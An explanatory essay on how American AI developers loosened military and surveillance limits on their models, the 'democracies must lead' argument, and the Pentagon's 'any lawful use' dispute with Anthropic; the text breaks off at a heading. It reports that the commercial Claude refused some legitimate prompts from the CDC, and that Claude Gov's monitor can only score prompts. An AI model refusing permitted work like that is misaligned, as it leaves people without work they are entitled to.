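# National security and democratic leadership as reasons for loosening limits on AI use

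## How AI companies limited military and surveillance uses, and how the limits changed

For several years, the leading American developers of large AI models had rules that barred customers from using the models for weapons work, and in some cases for any military work. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each removed such a rule or made an exception to it, and Anthropic wrote exceptions for selected government agencies. By July 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all held contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025). In public, the companies most often justified the changes by saying that democracies must lead in AI. Critics suspect that money was a bigger reason, and the Pentagon's leaders object to companies setting such limits at all.

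### Where a limit sits

A use restriction is a rule in which an AI developer forbids customers from using its models for certain purposes. Some restrictions are enumerated prohibitions, which name a forbidden use, such as "weapons", and apply even if that use is legal. Others set a legality standard, which lets customers do anything the law allows and sometimes refers to international law or human rights. The two approaches differ greatly in military matters because much of what an army does is lawful. In The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, said that developing weapons and waging war are lawful "to various extents", so a rule that stresses compliance with the law differs from a plain ban.

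A company's most visible restrictions are in its statement of principles, where it tells the public what it will and will not build. Google's 2018 list is the best-known example. Such a list formally binds only the company, but it also limits customers, who cannot buy what the company has decided not to deploy. Outsiders have little means of enforcing the list, and the company can rewrite it at any time.

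A usage policy is closer to an ordinary rule, since every customer accepts it as a condition of service. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, customers may not use its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", and they need the company's approval before any national security or intelligence use. Meta also attaches a usage policy to Llama, a family of models that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

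A contract with a particular customer can override the public policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6 of that year, lets the company "tailor use restrictions" for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The current version keeps this clause, and OpenAI also grants exceptions case by case. The public text therefore doesn't show what a given agency may do. Anthropic's public policy bans using its model, Claude, for battlefield management and for software that handles targeting or fire control. The version that applied to the Pentagon was looser. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the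 Pentagon.

The same ruling describes how far Anthropic can enforce such a rule, based on facts that neither side disputes. For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires users to agree to the usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has much weaker safeguards. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The limits that apply specifically to the Pentagon are contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the department uses the model.

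Technical safeguards can also block work that nobody objects to. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency.

### What a language model can do for a military

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and code to produce answers, summaries, plans or software on request. Developers build it for general use, and the same ability lets it summarize court filings or intercepted messages. Leaving out the military abilities is hardly possible without leaving out the civilian ones, so a developer who wants to stay out of military work has to forbid military uses.

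Much of the military work is routine. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the software company Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults sooner. He also wrote that Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other firms, was adapting Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". In January 2024 The Intercept could still write that nothing OpenAI offered would plausibly kill anyone directly, since ChatGPT cannot fly a drone or fire a missile, and that its likely military uses were indirect, such as writing code or processing procurement orders.

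Two years later the uses had moved closer to operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said the Pentagon and other security agencies used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. In intelligence analysis, a model reads, translates and summarizes far more reports than a staff could, and points out connections among them. In planning, it drafts courses of action and checks them against constraints such as fuel or distance. Cyber operations use its skill with code to find flaws in programs, which operators can then repair or exploit.

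Target selection is the most contested of these uses, and it is older than the language models. Under Project Maven, a Pentagon program of the late 2010s, Google built software that labeled objects in drone footage, such as cars, buildings and people. Roland Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that such labels can help a human operator identify, verify and select targets for a strike. According to Asia Times, Israel's military has relied on AI tools to identify potential targets in Gaza, often inaccurately.

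Maven's original software recognized images, but a language model could do a later part of the same job, such as combining scattered reports into a single case for treating a building as a target. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), said it was providing generative AI models inside several of its data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project. The office did not specify what the models do there.

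### Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance

Most of the later argument concerns two uses, one of which is lethal autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. A clear example is a drone that soldiers release over a town to find and kill enemy fighters, and that determines by itself who counts as a fighter.

A case is borderline when people set the terms of an attack but don't decide on each strike. Suppose a commander limits a group of drones to tanks, to one valley and to the next hour, and the drones then choose and hit tanks on their own. These drones fit the definition, but they might well be acceptable under OpenAI's 2026 *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which asks that people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration, but does not require "a human decision on every discrete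 system action". Amodei applies the term "fully autonomous" to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and people disagree about whether the commander's advance instructions keep a human in the loop.

Domestic mass surveillance means collecting or analyzing data on a country's own residents in bulk, without reason to suspect each person. A government that used a model to identify likely protesters from every resident's phone records would be doing this under any interpretation of the term.

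It is harder to tell whether the limits cover data that the government buys. Amodei points out that US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A capable model can combine these records into a picture of a person's life, for millions of people at once. An agency might say that it bought the records lawfully and is searching them for a handful of foreign agents. Amodei argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. OpenAI's principles rule out domestic collection and analysis that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", but this may not cover a purchase that the law permits and an agency's own rules govern.

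### From Google's pledge to the Pentagon contracts

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel Project Maven and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Management declined to cancel the contract, but it wrote a policy on AI use and did not seek another contract when the work ended.

- June 7, 2018: Google published a set of AI principles that included weapons and some surveillance among the applications it would not pursue, as Kevin Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that day. Only days before, the company had confirmed that it would not renew the drone-footage contract, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.
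- January 10, 2024: OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses. It kept a ban on developing or using weapons.
- June 2024: Anthropic announced contractual exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis.
- November 2024: Meta opened Llama to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. It made the same offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as NDTV reported.
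- February 4, 2025: Google replaced its 2018 principles, and the list of applications it would not pursue disappeared, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same day.
- July 14, 2025: The Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) had made its own contract public on June 16.

The old limits were narrower than many accounts of their removal suggest. In 2018, Google ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". SiliconANGLE describes this pledge more broadly, as covering AI tools that could be used for weapons or surveillance. Software that labels drone footage could arguably have passed Google's weapons test. In the same pledge, Google said it would keep working with the military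 on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. Over the next three years, Trope recounts, it won work on detecting corrosion on Navy vessels, on Air Force aircraft maintenance and on part of a large CIA cloud contract.

In 2025 Google dropped the wording that named weapons and surveillance but kept the list's other two items as general tests. Those items had ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, the company promised to weigh benefits against risks and to "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Of all the changes, this one most plainly replaced specific prohibitions with a legality standard.

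OpenAI publicized its change less. In its changelog for January 10, 2024, it described the policies as "clearer" and more specific to each service, and did not mention the military. A company spokesman told The Intercept that everyone, including militaries, was still barred from using its tools to develop or use weapons, and that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In the same article, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, predicted that the narrower wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons. She thought the distinction disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. That December, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a defense company, to improve defenses against drone attacks.

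Meta and Anthropic kept their general bans but made exceptions for certain customers. Meta's policy still forbade everyone else to use Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" or for espionage. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions were modest. They applied only to models below a certain level of risk, and the company kept its restrictions on weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations. Permission for offensive cyber operations came later, and was part of the Pentagon's terms by January 2026.

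When the Pentagon signed contracts with AI developers in 2025, the developers' own rules still applied, at least formally. OpenAI said that every use under its contract had to be consistent with its usage policies, and its examples were mostly administrative, such as improving how service members get health care. A month later, the Pentagon described a broader range of areas where it expected to use commercial AI, including "our warfighting domain".

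In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause permitting "any lawful use". The department had already demanded this of Anthropic the previous fall. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that exclusion unlawful.

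## The developers' case that democracies must lead in military AI

When Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause in January 2026, technology executives had been arguing publicly for military AI for two and a half years. Most of their case is in six texts. The earliest and bluntest is *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), a New York Times essay by Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a data analysis company that works with the Pentagon. Karp compared the choice facing AI engineers to the one that faced the builders of the atomic bomb, and urged the engineers to go ahead. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post in July 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states, with "no third option".

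In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority. The same month, OpenAI (2024) explained its approach to national security, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on the subject. Clegg's post on Llama came out in November. Google's post followed in February 2025, signed by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

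Only Karp writes mainly about weapons. Altman does not mention the American military at all, and Manyika and Hassabis touch on national security in passing. None of the authors sets out every step, but their claims fit together into one argument:

1. AI will largely decide which states hold military power.
2. Authoritarian states will build military AI whatever democracies do, and will use it without restraint.
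3. Democracies use such power more accountably.
4. Democracies cannot stay ahead without the private companies that build the best models.
5. Therefore a developer that can help democracies lead should help, and should drop its blanket bans on military use.

### Support for the premises

For the first premise, Karp draws on Thomas Schelling, a game theorist who wrote in the 1960s that the power to hurt is bargaining power. A state negotiates from strength if it can use force and its opponent believes that it will. Karp thinks that "hard power in this century will be built on software", and he points to Palantir's own customers, the American and allied agencies that use its programs to select targets, plan missions and study satellite images. Amodei's claim is about "powerful AI", his term for systems that did not exist when he wrote and that would have, roughly, expert-level skill in science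 and engineering. His version therefore depends on a forecast, while readers can test Karp's against wars already under way.

The second premise is that authoritarian states will go ahead regardless and would use AI badly. Karp writes that adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates" about the merits of the technology. Altman cites China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's warning that the winner of the AI race will rule the world. Altman expects authoritarian states to make companies hand over user data, to spy on their own citizens in new ways and to build new cyberweapons. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic writes that autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may free them from that need.

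Only the first of these claims makes holding back look futile. A rival that would use AI badly might still accept a mutual limit, which could be better for democracies than leading in military AI. The stated ambitions that Altman cites are weak evidence that such an agreement is impossible, and China's actions matter more.

The third premise compares democracies with dictatorships, and the six texts mostly assert it rather than argue for it. Clegg notes that the United States and many allies have committed to a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Karp concedes that his country is "far from perfect", and Amodei writes that societies under the rule of law promise everyone equal rights but often fail to deliver them. These concessions do little to weaken the argument, which requires only that a democracy is more likely than a dictatorship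 to notice and correct an abuse of power.

The comparison with Oppenheimer fails at the fourth premise. In 1942 the American government set up its own weapons laboratory and appointed him to lead it, whereas private companies build today's leading models. Altman credits the American lead to the companies, entrepreneurs and academics whom the political system left free to innovate, and Amodei says that his strategy will require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. Karp writes that Silicon Valley engineers owe a moral debt to the country that made their fortunes possible, yet many of them will write software to place advertisements but refuse to write it for the Marines. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis similarly called Google "duty bound" to help where it is "uniquely suited and capable of helping".

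If the premises hold, they support a serious objection to blanket bans on military use. A usage policy restrains the customers who obey it, but not a rival state's military. If a hostile cyber unit used a model to search for flaws in the software of American power stations, a ban on all military work would prevent the American unit defending those stations from using the best American model to find and repair the flaws first. The ban would weaken the side more likely to use AI within the law without restraining the attacker.

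### How far ahead, and with which models

The developers agree that democracies should lead, but they mean different things by it. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that AI could help democracies deter adversaries and even prevent conflict. A state can deter an attack without being stronger than its rival, as long as the rival expects to lose more than it gains. Hassabis described a mostly defensive aim to Axios, with research putting defenses against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks ahead of the attacks themselves. Karp thinks durable peace often depends on a credible threat of war, but beyond deterrence he also wants the United States and its allies to keep a long-term advantage that constrains their adversaries. He has since put it more crudely, telling an interviewer, "You scare the crap out of your adversaries", as quoted in Current Affairs' *The Fables of Weapons Dealers*.

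Amodei goes furthest. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to think it will advance democracy or peace in the same way, and he worries that it will improve the propaganda and surveillance on which autocrats rely. He concludes that democracies have to influence the outcome themselves. His best guess at how to do this is an "entente strategy", which he says is roughly the one described in a then-forthcoming paper from RAND, a policy research institute.

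Under Amodei's strategy, a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up its own systems quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition then uses its lead to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick, and offers a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain than competing with a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes that even a temporary lead could bring about an "eternal 1991", in which the victory that liberal democracy seemed to have won at the end of the Cold War becomes permanent. He admits that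 this would be very difficult and would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to threaten and when to share.

The entente is a plan for dominance, so it requires more of developers than deterrence does. Matching a rival may be enough to deter it, but it is not enough for the entente to succeed, because an equally matched rival has no reason to give up.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replied that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that if the West follows the entente strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. His main point is that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes, because he expects developers to build AI that matches people at essentially all mental work before anyone knows how to control it. He wants each country to adopt binding safety standards in its own interest, allow every AI tool that meets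 them, and hold back systems that nobody can control.

A reader commenting on the essay says the disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei depends on whether one fears losing control of AI more than permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark's objection is strong against Amodei's call to scale quickly but much weaker against military use itself, because Tegmark considers today's military AI a controllable tool. He reasons that commanders do not want to lose control of their technology either.

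The authors also disagree about who should have access to the models. Altman wants American companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, but he also wants open models to be readily available to developers in friendly countries. Amodei would deny adversaries the hardware. Clegg expects a single open standard for AI to emerge "whether the United States engages or not", as happened with the operating systems Linux and Android. He wants that standard to be American because he expects it to become part of the world's manufacturing, finance and commerce. In his view, a country leads when others build on its models, even if its rivals can download them too. Meyer (2024), writing in Fortune, thought it might be hard to convince the US government that a truly open standard served its national security.

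Because anyone can download Llama, it gives democracies nothing that their rivals lack, which weakens the military side of Clegg's case. But open access also supports his case against Meta's own ban. Users can ignore Llama's usage policy in private, and American agencies and large defense contractors are among the least likely to do so. Of all the bans that developers loosened, this one probably came closest to restraining only users who follow the rules.

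### From leading to lifting a particular ban

Someone could accept all four premises and still think that Google should have kept its pledge on weapons. The first half of the conclusion, that a capable developer should help, follows fairly easily. The second half needs another premise, that this particular ban holds back work on which the democracies' lead depends and that the gain from lifting the ban outweighs the harm the ban prevents. None of the six texts states this premise. It fails if other suppliers can do the work about as well, or if an exception for a few agencies would do as much good as repeal.

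The developers' own policies show that the general argument for democratic leadership in AI is compatible with different limits on its use. OpenAI dropped its broader ban on military use in January 2024. That October it wrote that democracies should lead in AI and, in the same statement, that its policies forbade anyone to use its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". It reviewed each national security project separately. Its examples were cyber defense with DARPA, paperwork at the US Agency for International Development and bioscience with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and none of them required it to give up the ban on weapons. Meta and Anthropic made exceptions for chosen governments, as one would expect from people who trust democracies in particular.

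Google's case is the hardest to reconstruct because it removed the most limits and gave the least explanation. In their post, Manyika and Hassabis never mention the old list of forbidden applications. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the post. Hassabis gave Axios fuller reasons ten days after the change. He said that large language models had become widely available, that many were now "commoditized", and that Western democratic values were under threat.

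The first of these reasons is hard to reconcile with his claim that Google is uniquely suited to help. If many companies sell similar models, a government loses little when one of them refuses. Google's refusal matters if it can do something others can't, but then the spread of models is no reason to change the rules. Hassabis might answer that general models are commodities while Google's expertise in cyber and biological defense is not. That is plausible, but his best examples did not require the change, because the 2018 principles had explicitly allowed cybersecurity work with the military and seem not to have barred biological defense either.

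The old surveillance clause covered only surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. Under the third premise, democracies should lead because they can be trusted to respect such norms, so it's also hard to see how their lead could depend on removing this clause. The repeal did not limit weapons work to democratic governments, although Manyika and Hassabis wrote that companies and governments "sharing these values" should work together. They promised to consider whether a project needs custom research or uses widely available technology, which may mean that Google considers itself less responsible for supplying what a customer could buy elsewhere.

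Two months later, in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis repeated that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He added that working with governments lets Google work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care. That may be a sound business reason, but it is unrelated to who leads in military AI.

Karp comes closest to supplying the missing premise for weapons, because he argues for lethal uses directly rather than for logistics or cyber defense. He writes that software is valuable to defense and intelligence agencies only if it can help them eliminate an enemy, and he objects specifically to engineers who refuse to build targeting systems. If he is right, a ban on weapons work excludes the software that produces military power, and exceptions for uses such as maintenance records do not fix that. He also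 has the most direct interest in the conclusion, since Palantir sells such systems. He discloses this and says that the interests of his company and his country are "fundamentally aligned".

### Whether the customer stays democratic

The third premise is about democracy as a form of government, but a developer signs a contract with a particular government, whose leaders change. A model that helps an accountable administration analyze intelligence will help its successor just as well, even if the successor ignores the courts. The objection is stronger because developers often write "democracies" when they mean mainly one country. Altman calls for a coalition led by the United States. In a 2025 paper on its program for other governments, OpenAI named among its guiding principles a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and the world's most advanced AI infrastructure "in America". If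 the leading democracy becomes less democratic, its allies may not have a lead of their own.

A critic in Current Affairs, an American magazine of politics and culture, raised this objection against Amodei, accusing him of sorting the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while he helped to arm the US military. The critic said the US president had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei's argument treats a government customer's accountability as fixed, which is a problem whatever one thinks of that president.

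Karp and Amodei both anticipated some of this. Karp calls American self-government a "fragile" experiment, but he defends it by comparison, since he thinks no other nation offers as much opportunity to people born outside the elite. This is a reason to choose the United States over its rivals today, but it doesn't address what a supplier should do if the country changes. Amodei devotes part of his essay to the struggle between democracy and autocracy inside each country. He hopes that once democracies control the strongest AI, uncensored information will undermine dictators, and that AI could help monitor violations of basic rights at home. He calls these ideas vague, and they depend on governments wanting to be monitored. His second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is firmer. According to The Decoder's summary, its central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways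 that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

OpenAI gave the most developed answer in July 2026, when it published its principles for national security work. It accepts outright the objection that powerful AI in the hands of "any government" risks concentrating power. It reserves the right to narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a government persistently departs from the principles. It also says that it is not the right institution to oversee a government, and offers to help courts, lawmakers and auditors do so. A month later, OpenAI said these overseers need help because small teams with "paper-era methods" can hardly review systems that work at machine speed.

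It would be easy to dismiss this as public relations, but it does change the argument.

The third premise, which the 2024 texts treated as settled, becomes a condition that a developer has to keep checking. That checking is the weak point, because a company can suspend a partnership over misuse only if it learns of the misuse. OpenAI accepts that its view into highly sensitive work may be limited, and the court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Meta is in a worse position because it cannot recall a model that an agency has already downloaded.

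OpenAI also leaves room to extend the case for arming democracies to some of their allies that may not qualify as democracies. It acknowledges that some important American allies and partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and says that strategic alignment may count in their favor, though it should not decide the matter alone.

### Where the argument stops

Suppose a rival fields drones that choose their own targets inside a marked area. Karp warns that hesitation over military AI "will be punished", so a democracy has reason to build such drones too. If the rival then lets its drones choose targets anywhere, the same reasoning applies again. The five steps include no point at which a developer should stop, because the second premise is that the rival never will. Hassabis came close to describing this problem when he told Axios that he did not think anyone should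 have lethal autonomous weapons, "but some countries are building them". He did not say what Google would do about it.

Google's stated safeguard is its new test, which weighs benefits against risks within the bounds of international law and human rights. Hassabis said that he trusted the company's committees and senior people to think such trade-offs through. The legal part of the test sets a loose limit, but the weighing sets none, because the argument counts the survival of democracy as a benefit and few risks look large beside that. Clegg also relies on international law, and makes the countries that use the technology responsible for following it.

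Karp wants engineers to build barriers that keep AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, air traffic control, and defense and intelligence networks, so that "the machine remains subordinate to its creator". A country can keep this limit even in an arms race, because a weapon that its owner can't control endangers the owner. But the barriers protect only against failures of control. They would not stop operators from using a system they fully control to sort every resident's phone records.

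Amodei's 2026 rule covers that case. On his premises, a democratic lead is worth having because democracies are accountable, so a use of AI that destroys accountability at home defeats the purpose of leading. The rule works well against domestic mass surveillance but less well for weapons, since a democracy can fight with autonomous drones abroad and still keep its elections and courts. Karp and Amodei show that the argument can include limits of its own. But neither limit follows from the wish to lead, so a developer has to decide to add it.

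OpenAI's record suggests how far a limit can move when a developer decides case by case. In its July 2026 principles, the company says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, or high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, made without appropriate human judgment. The principles do not rule out offensive military operations, and they allow some work on targeting after closer review. Less than two years earlier, the company had described its policies as forbidding anyone to use its technology to harm people. Its public usage policy still bans weapons work, with exceptions, but the principles describe an "evolution" that the company attributes to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats, all of which can change further.

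Agreement among rivals would provide another kind of stopping point. Altman, despite his claim that there was "no third option", wanted a continuing dialogue with China and suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis told Axios (2025) that rules on AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that a race makes the technology harder to keep safe. Semafor reported that by July 2026 he was calling for an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if it found major risks. His proposal concerns research on the most advanced models and would not by itself limit how a military uses the models it already has.

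OpenAI's principles leave the hardest choices about military uses to its government customers. The company writes that some ways of protecting people involve force and intrusions on privacy, and that as long as governments answer to their publics and act within the rule of law, "those decisions belong to them".

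## The case that elected governments, not companies, should set the limits

The Pentagon's leaders go further than OpenAI and object to a company keeping any limits of its own on lawful military use. They think a company has no right to decide how a democracy fights, even if its limits are sensible, because that decision belongs to officials whom voters can remove.

### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth turned this view into a purchasing rule in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. Most of it is about speed. Hegseth wants AI agents to help at every stage "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). He also wants vendors' newest models running on Pentagon systems within 30 days of public release. He accepts that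 a model may not always do what people intend, but writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth writes in the strategy, under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism", that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among the "blockers" that the strategy was meant to eliminate.

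Suppose a commander's staff wants a model to rank houses for a night raid. If the vendor forbids targeting, the staff has to ask whether ranking houses counts as targeting, and the vendor's interpretation of its rule matters. Under a clause that allows any lawful use, the staff only has to ask government lawyers whether the law permits it.

Hegseth hardly argues for this rule in the memorandum. He calls military AI a race, much as the developers do. The argument from democracy came mostly from officials and their supporters in the following months, as the dispute with Anthropic became public. They tend to treat three separate claims as one: that officials answer to voters and executives don't (accountability), that a supplier's limits may cause AI to fail soldiers during an operation (reliability), and that a military cannot keep track of different rules for each vendor (uniformity). These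 claims rest on different evidence and need different remedies.

### Accountability

Emil Michael, a former Silicon Valley executive (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*), is now the Pentagon's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he says that in a democracy, Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. He calls it "not democratic" for a company to add its own prohibitions, because doing so makes policy "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

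Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that Congress decides what is allowed, and that the Pentagon, which answers to an elected president, decides when and how to use the country's military power. He adds that nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to make either decision.

Thompson also quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, who points out that even a limit everyone accepts has to be interpreted by someone. If a contract bans autonomous weapons except for defense, someone must decide whether defense includes protecting a ship during an offensive or stationing a carrier group off a hostile coast, and whoever decides is making military policy. This is the strongest part of the accountability argument because it holds even when the two sides agree on the wording of a limit.

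Critics of the Pentagon can make this argument too. David Gantt, a law student at Harvard, agrees with both of Anthropic's red lines and calls the government's retaliation an abuse of power. But in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) argues that the company should not be the one to draw those lines. He calls it "reverse regulation" when private firms dictate how public institutions may use a technology. A new chief executive or board could revise the terms, and the public would have no recourse.

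Gantt also thinks that private limits weaken the demand for public ones. If a contract quietly restricts autonomous weapons, voters don't learn whether the Pentagon would have restricted them itself, and Congress has less reason to act. His precedent is the Church Committee, the 1970s Senate inquiry that exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. Public anger then led to a surveillance law in 1978.

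The Anthropic dispute supports only part of this argument. The public heard about the Pentagon's demands because a company had set limits and refused to drop them, and Gantt himself says the standoff "produced a spectacle". If the supplier had set no limits, voters would have had no dispute to notice. His argument is stronger on what would have happened if the Pentagon had agreed.

### Reliability

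In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, CDR Salamander (2026) transcribes an August podcast interview with Michael. Michael recalls asking Anthropic whether AI could pick out the decoys in a drone swarm approaching a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and aim a laser at the real drones. He says Anthropic thought it could work on that. He then raised his favorite example, a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves two minutes to respond, and says he was told, "call me".

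Anthropic denies this, but Michael says 20 people in the room heard it. He gave a less dramatic account in a declaration to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. There he said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

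The worry is reasonable whichever account of the meeting is correct. If a limit has exceptions, someone has to grant them, and in combat there may be no time to ask. A supplier can write the exceptions in advance, but then its lawyers have to predict which situations will arise in combat.

In a March 2 memorandum, Michael made the larger claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The court record contradicts this for deployed Claude models, which do not change and which Anthropic cannot alter or shut down. The government has since backed away from the claim.

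Anthropic still controls the next version of Claude because it trains each model itself, and the Pentagon wants new models within a month of release. A federal appeals court relied on this point in September 2026 when it upheld a separate order excluding Claude. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

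The point is sound, but it applies to every outside supplier. The same is true of one judge's remark, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, that the model is "a fundamental black box". In the district court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is in itself no riskier than other such models. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Those tests protect against a faulty or altered model better than a contract clause does, although Hegseth's 30-day target leaves less time for them.

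The clause cannot control a model's behavior either. A model that learned in training to refuse certain requests may refuse them whatever the contract permits. Michael worries about a bias in Claude that new contract terms would not have removed. Semafor quoted him as saying that if the model has a "policy bias" from Anthropic's culture and constitution (the document that describes how Claude should behave), he doesn't want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons for him, though Boeing was welcome to build commercial jets with it.

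Anthropic also defended its proposed limits on grounds of reliability. Amodei told Michael in January that they came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A soldier can suffer because a tool is unavailable, or because it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. The developer probably knows more about how its model fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the harm a delay can do. Michael would let the user decide, as with aircraft, since Boeing and Lockheed don't tell the Pentagon where it can fly their planes. But manufacturers do tell pilots what speeds and loads an aircraft can bear, and Amodei presented at least the limit on autonomous weapons as a similar warning.

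### Uniformity

CDR Salamander, a military blogger, served at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul, where the job included planning around "national caveats", the restrictions that each country placed on its own troops. A district might have 2,500 soldiers but only 100 who could go on combat missions, because the countries that had sent most of the others did not let them leave the base. Michael's account of Anthropic's contract, with its "25 pages of restrictions", reminded Salamander of those caveats.

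A military that uses several models could face the same difficulty. An intelligence unit might translate intercepted messages with one company's model, look for patterns with another's and draft plans with a third. If each company defines surveillance or targeting differently, the staff has to check three sets of terms before passing work from one model to the next. Hegseth wants to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models, and few of them will know the terms. He also wants the Pentagon to be able to replace the components of its systems quickly, but a replacement model with different prohibitions would change what a unit may do.

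This argument is a practical case for one set of rules, but not for "any lawful use" in particular. The Pentagon could write Anthropic's two prohibitions into its standard contract, and every vendor's model would then have the same limits. The 25 pages are also a poor guide to the final dispute, because Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions by then. The force in Kabul did operate with its caveats, presumably because the alternative was fewer troops.

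### How this differs from the developers' argument

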